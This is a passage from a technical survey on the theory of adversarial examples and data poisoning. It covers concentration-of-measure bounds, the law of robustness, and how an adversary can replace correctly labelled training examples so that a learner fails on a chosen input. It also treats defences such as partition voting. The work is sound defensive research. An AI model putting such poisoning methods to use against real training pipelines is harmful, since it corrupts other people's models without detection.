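The results so far assume that the distribution of all inputs is concentrated. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) assumes this for each class separately, so the classes can lie far apart. Each class's distribution must satisfy Talagrand's transport-cost inequality, which compares two ways of measuring how much one distribution differs from another.

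The first is the Wasserstein distance W₂. Think of two distributions μ and ν as two arrangements of the same amount of sand. Among all ways of rearranging one into the other, W₂(ν, μ) is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance that the grains travel. The other measure is the relative entropy KL(ν‖μ), the average under ν of the logarithm of the density ratio between ν and μ. A distribution μ satisfies the inequality with constant σ² if every distribution ν with a density relative to μ obeys

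W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)).

Shifting a Gaussian with standard deviation σ by a distance a gives W₂ = a and KL = a²/(2σ²), so the two sides are equal.

Concentration follows from this in a few lines, by an argument of Katalin Marton. Let μ be the distribution of one class and B the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes. Restrict μ to B. The density ratio is then 1/μ(B) everywhere on B, so the relative entropy is ln(1/μ(B)). Restrict μ also to the points more than r away from B, for which the relative entropy is ln(1/(1 − μ(B_r))). Rearranging one of these restricted distributions into the other means moving every grain at least r. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going by way of μ gives

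r ≤ σ√(2·ln(1/μ(B))) + σ√(2·ln(1/(1 − μ(B_r)))).

If the classifier errs on 1% of the class, a perturbation budget of 6.07σ is enough to fool it on 99%. The exact figure for Gaussian data is 4.65σ.

Dohmatob gives several kinds of distribution that satisfy the condition:

- **Strongly log-concave densities.** The density is proportional to exp(−v(x)), where v curves upwards in every direction at least as fast as it does for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Gaussians with unequal variances qualify, with σ the largest standard deviation.
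- **Uniform distributions on positively curved surfaces.** If the Ricci curvature, a measure of how strongly the surface curves on average around each direction, is at least R everywhere, then σ is 1/√R. For the unit sphere in n dimensions this is 1/√(n − 2).
- **Images of these distributions under smooth maps.** A map that stretches distances by at most L multiplies σ by L. This covers the image generators of Fawzi and colleagues and the cube of Shafahi and colleagues.
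- **Moderately distorted versions.** Multiplying the density by a factor that stays between two positive limits leaves the inequality in place with a larger σ.

Dohmatob calls the first group "log-concave", but his theorem does not cover every density that is log-concave in the usual, broader sense. For example, the density proportional to exp(−|x|) is log-concave, but its tails are too heavy for the transport-cost inequality.

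The theorem measures distances within the support of each class. On the concentric spheres, the adversary therefore stays on the original sphere, and every successful attack produces a real mistake. When the classes overlap, as two Gaussians do, the result concerns corrupted instances instead. The theorem requires a positive error rate within the class, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier on well-separated classes.

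The paper also contains two errors. The printed bound on the average distance to B is missing a factor of √2. The correct version is

σ·(√(2·ln(1/μ(B))) + √(π/2)),

which Dohmatob uses when he applies the theorem to spheres. The second error affects a headline result. Corollary 1 states that in flat space an adversary can fool any imperfect classifier by changing each coordinate by only about σ√(2·ln(1/μ(B))/n). The proof assumes that an L2 ball of radius r√n fits inside an L-infinity ball of radius r, but the inclusion runs the other way.

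The corollary fails when the error region is a half-space. Suppose the data are Gaussian with n = 10,000 and σ = 1, and the classifier errs on the 1% of inputs with the smallest first coordinate. According to the corollary, changing each coordinate by at most 0.061 should fool the classifier on 99% of inputs. But only the first coordinate affects whether it errs, and a change of 0.061 there raises the adversarial risk from 1% to just 1.2%. The theorem does imply the weaker bound without the factor 1/√n, since an L2 perturbation of length r changes no coordinate by more than r.

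Dohmatob's experiments seemed to support the corollary. In his simulated data, the means of the two classes differ by the same amount in every coordinate. Small changes to all the coordinates then add up along the direction that separates the classes, so the factor 1/√n is right for a boundary perpendicular to that direction. He also attacked a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST digits, and its accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as the L-infinity budget grew. The steep fall shows that most images are at similar distances from a successful attack, but it doesn't test the predicted size of those distances.

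### Random networks instead of random inputs

Daniely used concentration on the orthogonal group to prove a different kind of theorem, in which a single input is fixed and the network's weights are random, as they are before training. He asked whether a small perturbation of that input changes the sign of the network's output.

The input consists of k vectors with d entries each, so its dimension n is kd. In an image, each vector would hold the values at one position. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every group of neighbouring positions. With the usual random weights, applying the same rotation to all k vectors has the same effect as replacing the weight matrix with an equally likely one. One can therefore imagine drawing the network first and then applying a random rotation to the input.

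The rest of the proof resembles the earlier ones. The rotated copies of the input form a space that inherits its concentration from SO(d). Suppose the network's output is positive on a substantial share of these copies and negative on another substantial share. Expanding either set by a small distance covers almost all the copies, so a randomly rotated input is almost always close to both sets. Rotating everything back gives a small perturbation of the original input.

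It remains to show that both signs are common. For activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as the hyperbolic tangent, reversing the input reverses the output. If d is even, this reversal is itself a rotation, so each sign covers half of the copies. Such a network can have any width and depth, and only its first layer has to be convolutional. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), either the output is exactly zero or its sign changes within a distance of

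τ·‖x‖_sp/√(d − 2).

The spectral norm ‖x‖_sp is the largest factor by which the d-by-k matrix of input values can stretch a vector. It is at most the input's length ‖x‖, and for a typical random input it is smaller by a factor of about √min(d, k).

For ReLU networks, which lack this symmetry, Daniely took about √(ln d) random copies of the input and showed that the last hidden layer represents them by clearly separated vectors. The random weights of the output layer then almost certainly give some copies positive values and others negative ones, so at least a fraction 1/ln d of the copies have each sign. This version requires a fixed number of layers, all convolutional, with enough channels in each.

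A fully connected network is the case k = 1. For d = 3,072, the theorem for symmetric activations guarantees that at least 99% of random networks change sign within a distance of 24% of the input's length. For a random linear classifier the true figure is 4.6%, so the constant is far from sharp. A colour image has three values per pixel, so d is only 3 and the result gives no useful bound. The bound becomes meaningful when each position carries many values.

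The argument doesn't use true labels, so the theorem concerns changed predictions rather than errors. It also applies to untrained networks and gives no method for finding the perturbation. Bartlett and co-workers had earlier shown that a single step along the gradient is enough to find one for fully connected random networks.

### Quantum states

Quantum classifiers take the state of a quantum system as their input. A pure state of an N-level system is a unit vector with N complex coordinates, so it is a point on a sphere in 2N real dimensions. Lévy's inequality applies directly to states chosen uniformly at random. *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* (Liu and Wittek, 2019) uses the concentration function to show that quantum classification becomes more vulnerable as the dimension grows.

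*Recent advances for quantum classifiers* (2021) describes the perturbation needed as scaling inversely with the dimension N. This fits the squared distance between state vectors, since the distance is of order 1/√N.

N grows quickly in the quantum case because each additional qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, doubles it. For ten qubits, a perturbation of length 0.10 raises a 1% error rate to 99% risk, and for 50 qubits, a length of about 10⁻⁷ is enough.

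These figures assume uniformly random states, which a classifier would rarely meet in practice. *Robust in Practice* (2020) argues that the theorem does not show whether the vulnerability persists on the small subset of states that encode real data such as images. An image with 3,072 pixels can vary in at most 3,072 independent ways, even when encoded in 50 qubits.

### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke used isoperimetry to work out how many parameters a smooth function needs to fit noisy data. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. If L is small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

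Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, states their assumption as follows. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, a random input x satisfies

P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−nt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. The standard example is a Gaussian scaled so that a typical input has length 1. If a model with p parameters fits m noisy training examples with an average squared error that is ε below the noise level, then, up to logarithmic factors,

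L ≥ ε·√(mn/p).

A function that fits below the noise level must correlate with the random errors in the labels. Under the assumption, the values of any fixed function vary by only about L/√n around their mean. Its average correlation with the noise over m examples is typically about L/√(mn), and the probability that it reaches ε is roughly exp(−ε²mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) appreciably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For any of them to reach ε, p must be at least about ε²mn/L², which rearranges to the law.

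If a model has about as many parameters as training examples, L must be of order ε√n. Keeping L fixed takes about mn parameters, or 150 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The dimension n appears in this formula because of the isoperimetry assumption. Peter recounts that Wu, Huang and Zhang, without that assumption, obtained only ε√(m/p) for models with suitably bounded weights.

The law differs from the theorems about error regions in what it implies for an adversary, because a large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any typical input. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee smoothness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-workers in which random features models stayed sensitive to perturbations however many parameters they had.

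Peter's own results relax the assumptions. The law keeps its rate if the probability of a deviation falls exponentially instead of like a Gaussian tail, as long as p is not too large compared with m. This extends the law to suitably scaled log-concave distributions, including some that Dohmatob's theorem does not cover, though the result is weaker by a factor logarithmic in n. For a mixture of several isoperimetric distributions, the average of their constants replaces the worst one. Of the other two extensions, one covers models with several outputs and the other covers training examples from a Markov chain, where each input depends on the one before.

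His constants are explicit but very conservative. For ε = 0.1 and a 1% probability of failure, even the basic version requires about three million training examples, 60 times as many as in CIFAR-10. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how the quantities scale than for calculating the size of an actual network.

The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure for classifiers. Doubling all the scores that a network computes doubles L without changing a single label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with the average distance S from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite collection of exp(p) classifiers, where p is at least m and plays the role of the number of parameters. If a classifier's error rate on the training set is at least ε below the best true error rate in the collection, then under mild conditions S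 is, with high probability, at most of order

(1/ε)·√(p/(mn)),

apart from a second term of order 1/√n. They conclude that a classifier can combine a close fit with a large S only if p is of order mn.

On a single isoperimetric distribution, however, concentration already limits S. If each of two labels covers at least 1% of the inputs, S is at most about 5.8·√(c/n), regardless of how many parameters the classifier has. To keep S fixed as n grows, a classifier must give almost every input the same label and treat the remaining training examples as isolated exceptions. Storing up to m exceptions with n coordinates each takes about mn numbers, so in this case the law describes how many parameters are needed to memorise the training set.

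von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. There the classes can lie far apart, and a classifier can have both common labels and a large S. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, S increased with the width of the network, along with its accuracy on test images.

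## Changing the training set instead of the input

In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes the training data rather than the input to the trained model. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the concentration argument to these attacks by treating each training set as a single point in a space.

A training set consists of m labelled examples (x₁, c(x₁)), …, (xₘ, c(xₘ)), with the inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. If each example counts as one coordinate, the training sets form a product space of dimension m. An adversary with tampering budget b may replace up to b examples, so it can turn a training set T into any set within Hamming distance b.

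The poisoning bound requires only that the examples be independent. Unlike the bounds on adversarial examples, it doesn't require a concentrated input distribution, so it applies even when the inputs are photographs.

### From rare failures to near certainty

Let F be the set of training sets from which the learning algorithm produces a bad model, and let δ be the probability that a random training set belongs to F. F takes the place of the error region. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' Theorem 4.5, a model is bad if its error rate exceeds a chosen level, and in their Theorem 4.8, it is bad if it misclassifies a particular input x. The proof is the same for both.

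1. By Talagrand's inequality for product spaces, the b-expansion of F contains all but a share exp(−b²/m)/δ of the training sets.
2. Setting this share equal to γ and solving for b gives b = √(m·ln(1/(δγ))).
3. If the training set T lies in the expansion, some member of F differs from it in at most b examples. The adversary replaces T with that member. Otherwise the adversary changes nothing.
4. The probability of a bad model therefore rises from δ to at least 1 − γ.

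The members of F are training sets that could have arisen by chance, so every example the adversary inserts is correctly labeled, and checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

Suppose that m = 10,000 and that an untouched training set leads to a bad model 1% of the time. To raise this to 99%, the adversary needs to replace at most about 304 examples, or 3% of the set. For m = 1,000,000, the bound is about 3,035 examples, or 0.3%. The bound grows like √m, so the share of the set it represents falls like 1/√m.

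The average number of training examples the adversary must change is lower than the maximum. The product-space bound on the average distance to F is √(m·ln(1/δ)/2), which is 152 for m = 10,000 and δ = 1%. An adversary with a limit only on the average number of changes can always move to the nearest member of F and make the bad event certain. Theorem 4.8 omits the division by 2, which would give 215, but the proof supports the smaller figure.

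The figure of 304 is close to the best possible. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a filter blocks everything if fewer than 4,884 of its 10,000 training messages are legitimate, and nothing otherwise. It then blocks a given legitimate message for about 1% of training sets. To make it block that message for 99% of training sets, an adversary must be able to replace 233 legitimate training messages with spam, so no bound that covers all learners can be lower than 233.

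### What the bound assumes

The learner must be deterministic, so that the same training set always produces the same model. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so they do not meet this condition directly. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that one can instead define the bad event F by the training set alone. For example, F could contain the training sets from which the learner misclassifies x more than half the time.

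The adversary knows the learning algorithm and the true labelling, and sees all m examples before replacing any. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist, but gives no efficient way to find them.

The probability δ is taken over training sets, not inputs, so the guarantee also depends on whether a learner's errors fall on the same inputs each time. Suppose every model the learner produces has an error rate of 1%. If the errors fall on different inputs each time, so that each input fails for 1% of training sets, an adversary can make almost any chosen input fail by replacing 304 training examples. If the errors always fall on the same inputs, δ is zero for all other inputs, and the theorem gives no guarantee about them.

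The version of the theorem about error rates is weaker than it may sound. A learner might usually have an error rate of 0.9% and exceed 1% on one training set in a hundred. The adversary can make it exceed 1% almost every time, but the error rate may rise only to 1.01%. This is one reason the theorem is compatible with the algorithms for learning from partly corrupted data that Diakonikolas and co-workers, and Lai and co-workers, introduced in 2016. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) points out that defences of this kind estimate the parameters of a distribution or limit a model's overall error rate, whereas the poisoning bound concerns the probability of a yes-or-no event.

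### An adversary who cannot choose the positions

Earlier work on poisoning gave the adversary less freedom and found much smaller effects. In 1985 Valiant proposed a model of malicious noise in which the adversary controls each training example independently with probability p and can replace the examples it controls with anything, including wrongly labelled ones. Kearns and Li, and later Bshouty and co-workers, used wrong labels to prove limits on learning from data with this kind of noise.

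In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied a milder version called p-tampering, in which the replacements must have correct labels. Their adversary works online and has to decide about each example before seeing the later ones. For a yes-or-no event of probability δ, they showed that p-tampering can raise the probability to at least

δ/(1 − p(1 − δ)).

With p = 3% and δ = 1%, this is only 1.03%. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, obtained the corresponding increase in polynomial time for losses that take any value between 0 and 1. The increase is at least p times the variance of the loss, and no multiple larger than p holds for every loss.

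An adversary can do much more damage by choosing which training examples to replace than by replacing random ones. Suppose a learner misclassifies an input x exactly when its 10,000 training examples include none of a certain rare type. A training set has 4.6 examples of that type on average, so the probability that it has none is e^(−4.6), or about 1%. An adversary who controls 300 random positions removes 3% of the rare examples on average, which raises the probability to only 1.15%. But 99% of training sets have at most ten rare examples, so an adversary who sees the whole set can raise the probability to about 99% with ten replacements.

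The distinction also determines whether learning remains possible when the adversary wants to raise the overall error rate. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved that p-tampering does not prevent PAC learning for any fixed p below 1, provided some rule in the family fits the data perfectly. Roughly a fraction 1 − p of the examples are untouched and still form a random sample, and the rest have correct labels, so a rule that fits the entire training set also fits a large random sample. If the adversary can assign wrong labels, however, controlling about half of the examples is enough to make the labels of a two-class problem completely random.

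When an adversary can choose which training examples to replace, PAC learning is still possible if the adversary must commit to each position before seeing the example there. Learning can fail if the adversary sees the example first, even when all replacements have correct labels. For example, two rules may differ only on a rare kind of input, and an adversary who replaces every such example leaves the learner with no way to tell the rules apart.

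### The link to collective coin-flipping

The same mathematics appears in cryptography. In collective coin-flipping, n parties each send one message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into a single bit. An adversary corrupts some of the parties and tries to control the result. If 10,000 parties each send a random bit and the majority wins, an adversary who can change up to 117 messages can raise the probability of a majority of ones from about 50% to 99%.

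Ben-Or and Linial conjectured in the 1980s that no rule is much harder to control than the majority rule. In 2018 Kalai, Komargodski and Raz made progress on this conjecture by proving that, when each party sends one message, an adversary who corrupts about √n parties can almost fix the outcome under any rule.

Poisoning is a version of this game. The training examples are the messages, and the rule runs the learner and returns 1 if the model is bad. But the adversary of Kalai and co-workers has to choose a party before seeing its message, and cannot always choose the direction in which to push the result. For instance, in the rare-type example, an adversary can ensure that x is classified correctly by inserting a single rare training example. To make the model misclassify x, the adversary has to remove all the rare examples, which is difficult without seeing where they are.

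*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) therefore lets the adversary see each example before deciding whether to replace it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park had introduced this kind of adversary for coin-flipping. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack can always push towards the bad event and runs in polynomial time, whereas the method of Kalai and co-workers takes exponential time.

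The proof tracks the probability of the bad event as the examples arrive. Let Pᵢ be that probability given the first i examples, if the remaining ones are random. It starts at δ and ends at 0 or 1. Without an adversary, Pᵢ is a martingale, so the expected value of Pᵢ₊₁ given the first i examples equals Pᵢ.

The adversary fixes a small threshold τ and intervenes only when one example could raise the probability by at least τ, or when the example that arrived would lower it by at least τ. Each intervention improves the probability by about τ or more, and the total improvement is at most 1, so the average number of interventions is at most about 1/τ. The examples that the adversary leaves alone move the probability in steps smaller than τ. By Azuma's inequality, m such steps rarely add up to a fall from δ to 0 if τ is small compared with δ/√m. The budget is therefore of order √m/δ.

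### Can an adversary find the replacements?

Many cryptographic systems are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation. One might hope to protect learning in the same way, since a theorem about existence does not rule out that suitable replacements are too hard to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that for common failures this hope is mistaken. Their adversary runs in polynomial time, inserts only correctly labelled examples, and raises the probability of misclassifying a chosen input from δ to 1 − γ with an average budget of at most

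(2/δ)·√(m·ln(2/γ)).

The factor 1/δ makes this bound much weaker than the existence bound when failures are rare. The table compares the two for m = 1,000,000 and a final probability of 99%. The existence bound limits the number of replacements in every case, while the other bound limits only the average number.

| Original probability of failure | Replacements that exist | Average budget in polynomial time (2018) |
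|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,302 | 9,207 |
| 10% | 2,628 | 46,000 |
| 1% | 3,035 | 460,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,393 | no useful bound |

In the last row, the formula gives more replacements than there are examples. For m = 10,000, this already happens at a failure probability of 1%.

Etesami and colleagues closed most of this gap. Their algorithm needs at most a constant times √(m·ln(1/(δγ))) replacements, which matches the existence bound up to the constant. Its running time is polynomial in m, 1/δ and 1/γ. It evaluates each replacement by the relative increase in the probability of failure instead of the absolute increase. Raising a probability from δ to 1 in steps that each multiply it by 1 + λ takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, which is why the factor 1/δ becomes a logarithm.

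A polynomial-time attack can still take very long. To check whether a training set belongs to F, the adversary has to train a model on it. Estimating a probability δ accurately enough to notice a relative change of 1/√m takes roughly m/δ random trials. For δ = 1% and m = 10,000, that is about a million training runs, and the adversary needs such estimates for many possible replacements. The theorem rules out security in the cryptographic sense, where the computation needed for an attack grows faster than any polynomial, but the attack may still be impractical against a large model.

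Etesami and colleagues also proved that some simpler methods cannot work efficiently. A method that fixes all its trial sets in advance needs exponentially many on average. So does a method that tests only sets close enough to the original to be acceptable answers. An efficient search must therefore examine training sets that differ from the original by more than the budget, even though its final answer must be within it.

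These algorithms work in any product space, so they also apply to adversarial examples. If the n coordinates of an input are independent and distance is Hamming distance, an adversary can find an error in polynomial time by changing on the order of √n coordinates, provided the error rate is not negligibly small. The adversary must be able to check the true label of any input it tries. Earlier results for such inputs showed only that a nearby error exists. Etesami and colleagues transferred their result to Gaussian data under L1 distance, using computable maps between the two spaces.

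### Where computational hardness does help

Inputs with dependent coordinates can behave differently. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification task that an adversary with unlimited computing power can attack but a polynomial-time adversary cannot, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The construction starts from any task whose classifier has a low error rate but a high adversarial risk under Hamming distance. It attaches to every input x a short digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier checks the signature and rejects the input if it is invalid. An adversary who changes x has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible in polynomial time. An adversary with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying all possibilities,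 and because the signature is short, changing it uses little of the perturbation budget.

The classifier also needs the public key that verifies the signature. A single key for the whole task would give it information that an ordinary learner does not receive, so Garg and colleagues draw a new pair of keys for each input and attach the public key to the input. They encode the public key with an error-correcting code so that an adversary must alter many coordinates to replace it with another key.

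This does not contradict the result for product spaces, because a signature depends on the rest of the input. The construction counts a rejection as a success for the classifier. That is not always realistic, since a self-driving car has to react to a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore gave a second task with two labels and no option to reject. Its adversarial risk is almost zero against polynomial-time adversaries and about one half against adversaries with unlimited computation.

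They also proved a converse. If the inputs can be sampled efficiently and a classifier is more robust against polynomial-time adversaries than against unlimited ones, then some problems in NP are hard on average. Any protection of this kind therefore depends on unproved assumptions about computational hardness. It is not known whether image classifiers can be protected this way.

Signing the training examples would not give the same protection against poisoning. The polynomial-time theorems allow the adversary to draw fresh examples from the true distribution, and these would come with valid signatures. The training examples would still be independent of one another, even if the coordinates within each example were not.

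### If failure is exponentially unlikely

Like the bounds on adversarial risk, the poisoning bound loses its force when failures are exponentially rare. If δ = exp(−κm) for some constant κ, it becomes

√(κm² + m·ln(1/γ)),

which is about √κ·m for large m. The theorem then leaves room for a learner that withstands changes to a constant share of its training set. The table uses κ = 0.01 and γ = 1%.

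| Examples, m | Sufficient replacements if δ = 1% | Sufficient replacements if δ = exp(−0.01m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 304 (3.0%) | 1,023 (10.2%) |
| 100,000 | 960 (1.0%) | 10,023 (10.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 (0.3%) | 100,023 (10.0%) |

For m = 10,000, an exponentially small δ here means a probability of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is far too small to measure by repeating the training.

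The inequality also implies that if at least half of all training sets are more than b replacements away from a failure on x, then δ is at most 2·exp(−b²/m). For example, a learner that withstands 500 replacements in half of its training sets of 10,000 examples fails on x with probability below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ when no examples are replaced. Ordinary learning guarantees are much weaker. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that these guarantees usually bound the failure probability only by some power of 1/m.

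### Voting over separate parts of the data

Voting among classifiers can make failures this rare. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and chooses the label with the most votes. Inserting or deleting an example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

Suppose there are 100 groups and two labels, and 90 classifiers vote for "cat" and 10 for "dog". If 39 votes change, "cat" still wins by 51 to 49. The votes therefore certify that no adversary can change this prediction with 39 insertions or deletions, whatever their computing power. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it may affect two groups.

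The certificate guarantees that the prediction will stay the same, but not that it is correct. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma studied the stronger problem of certifying that a prediction is correct under attack.

Voting reduces δ. Suppose, for example, that m = 10,000, each group has 100 examples, and each classifier is right about x with probability 90%. The groups are separate, so their errors are independent, and the probability that at least half of the classifiers are wrong is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. If the group size stays at 100, this probability falls exponentially as m grows. For m = 10,000, the concentration bound guarantees only that 762 replacements are enough to make failure 99% likely. The number needed may be much lower. If one replacement is enough to change any group's vote, 46 replacements are enough to make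 failure 99% likely.

Small groups produce more votes, but each classifier has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST and against nine on CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a small sample than photographs are, which probably explains much of the difference.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, used voting to prove a general theorem. Their adversary knows which input the learner will face and chooses the replacements to target it. If the budget b grows more slowly than m, every PAC-learnable family of rules remains learnable, with a certificate for most predictions. The final classifier is a vote, so it may not belong to the original family.

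This works because of how the groups are sized. With √(m/b) examples in each group, there are √(mb) groups, and b replacements can spoil at most a share √(b/m) of them. For m = 1,000,000 and b = 100, there are 10,000 groups of 100 examples, and the adversary can spoil at most 1% of the votes. If m grows faster than b, the groups become larger and the spoiled share tends to zero. If the adversary can also reorder the training set, Gao and colleagues assign examples to groups by their content instead of their position.

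A simpler method is enough if the adversary does not know the learner's random choices. The learner trains on a random sample of √(m/b) examples, where m is the size of the training set and b is the number of examples the adversary replaces. With a million examples and 100 replacements, the learner samples 100 examples, and the probability that at least one is a replacement is at most 1%. This method keeps the classifier within the original family of rules but provides no certificate.

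### When the adversary controls a fixed share

The condition that b grows more slowly than m is necessary in general. Gao and colleagues proved that if the adversary can replace a constant share of the examples, robust learning of linear classifiers is impossible for some distributions. The adversary could push the expected error rate up to one.

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, an adversary needs to control an even smaller share of the examples. Gao and colleagues studied rules that divide the sphere in half with a plane through its centre, and required the learner to return such a rule. They wrote the budget as B/√n and proved that learning under attack is possible only if B grows more slowly than m. The share an adversary needs therefore falls like 1/√n.

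An adversary who relabels a small share of the training examples can make a learner misclassify almost any chosen point on a high-dimensional sphere, because most of the sphere lies close to every equator. If the true boundary is an equator, tilting it by an angle θ changes the labels on a share θ/π of the sphere. In three dimensions, the median point is 30 degrees from the boundary, so tilting the boundary past it changes one sixth of the labels. For n = 3,072, the median angle is 0.7 degrees, and the tilt changes only 0.4% of the labels. If the adversary relabels the training examples in that share of the sphere, the entire set fits the tilted rule, and the learner cannot tell that the original rule was different. Relabelling about 1.5% is enough for 99% of possible targets.

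Gao and colleagues also attacked nearest-neighbour methods, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data. The more accurate methods, particularly convolutional networks, tended to be easier to poison. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to limit overfitting, did not help. They suggest that complex models fit individual training examples more closely, which may give an adversary more influence over a particular prediction.

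## Distributions on which accurate and robust classifiers exist

Each bound on adversarial risk depends on at least one of three assumptions: that the classifier's errors have non-negligible probability, that no class is too dense, or that the inputs are concentrated. If one of a bound's assumptions fails, a classifier may be both accurate and robust.

### Exponentially small errors

By Lévy's inequality, we only need to consider spherical caps to find how small the error rate on the sphere must be for points to lie an average distance of at least t from the nearest error.

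Let the cap start at an angle t above the equator. A point outside it at angle θ is t − θ from its edge. The angles average to zero, so the average distance is t, plus a tiny amount because points inside the cap count as zero instead of negative. Integrating the sphere's cross-section, which is proportional to (cos θ)ⁿ⁻², from t to the pole and dividing by the total gives, for large n,

μ(E) ≈ (cos t)ⁿ⁻¹ / (sin t · √(2πn)).

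The table gives this error rate for two average distances, measured as angles.

| Dimension n | Error rate for t = 0.1 | Error rate for t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁷⁶ |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁷⁰ |

If the error rate falls like exp(−κn), the average distance can stay as large as arccos(e^(−κ)). If it falls more slowly than exponentially, the largest possible average distance tends to zero.

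A learner whose error rate falls like 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, would need about 10¹⁷⁶ examples to keep its errors 0.5 away at n = 3,072. A learner that identifies the true rule exactly, as FIND-S does for short conjunctions, avoids this problem because its error rate drops to zero after a moderate number of examples.

### Classes confined to a tiny volume

The density theorems for the sphere and the cube guarantee nothing about a class that occupies an exponentially small part of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked whether classes must be this small for a robust classifier to exist. They call such classes "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

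The theorem of Pal and colleagues concerns inputs in the unit ball and L2 perturbations of length up to r that never take a data point outside the ball. It uses the corrupted-instance definition. If some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ, then for at least one class k there is a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of the class and satisfies

Vol(S) ≤ Vol(A)·exp(−nr),

where A is the region that the classifier labels k. If all K classes are equally common, every class has such a set, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest region in place of Vol(A).

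The proof has three steps.

1. The adversarial risk is an average over the classes, so for some class k it is at most δ.
2. Let S be the points of A that are at least r from any other label. At least 1 − δ of class k lies in S.
3. Adding a ball of radius r to S gives a set inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of Vol(A) is at least the n-th root of Vol(S) plus r times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume. Since A lies inside the unit ball, Vol(S) is at most (1 − r)ⁿ·Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nr)·Vol(A).

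This condition is weaker than it looks. If no perturbation of length r can take a data point out of the unit ball, all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − r, whose volume is (1 − r)ⁿ times that of the unit ball. Every class is therefore exponentially localised, whatever the classifier. The theorem only multiplies this bound by the fraction of the ball labelled k, which improves it by a factor of two if two labels cover half the ball each.

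The half-sphere bound gives a more informative condition on the sphere. If a label covers at most half the sphere and n = 3,072, a classifier can protect 99% of the class against perturbations of size 0.1 only if that 99% lies in a region covering about one 7-millionth of the sphere.

A high degree of localisation does not guarantee robustness, or even accuracy, because two classes can occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition they call strong concentration. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within distance 2r of the other classes' sets. This condition guarantees that a classifier with adversarial risk at most δ + γ exists.

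The classifier gives label k to every point that is within r of S_k but not within r of any other class's set, and label 1 to all remaining points. If x is in S_k and more than 2r from every other set, a perturbation of length r leaves it within r of S_k and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. The proof relies on the distance between the classes, not their volumes. In a concentrated space, however, this separation forces all but one of the classes to be small.

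Pal and colleagues illustrate this with an example on the sphere. Class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of a pole, with a density that rises so steeply towards the pole that all angles from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is unbounded, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for that class. Pal and colleagues place the decision boundary at the edge of class 1, so a perturbation of 0.01 can change the label of 10% of that class.

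A much better boundary exists, because nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.47 from class 1. If the boundary is at an angle of 0.8 from the pole and n = 3,072, the error rate is still negligible. A perturbation of 0.7 then cannot change the label of any point in class 1, and can change the label of only about one in 23,000 points in class 2. This boundary would work equally well if class 1 were evenly spread over its cap.

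### Data near low-dimensional subspaces

In Pal and colleagues' second example, the two classes are uniform over thin slabs of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. Class 1 covers the points whose first coordinate is within w/2 of zero, and class 2 covers the points whose second coordinate is within w/2 of zero. The slabs intersect, but the classifier from the general construction has an adversarial risk of at most w/2 + 2r. For w = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this bound is about 20%.

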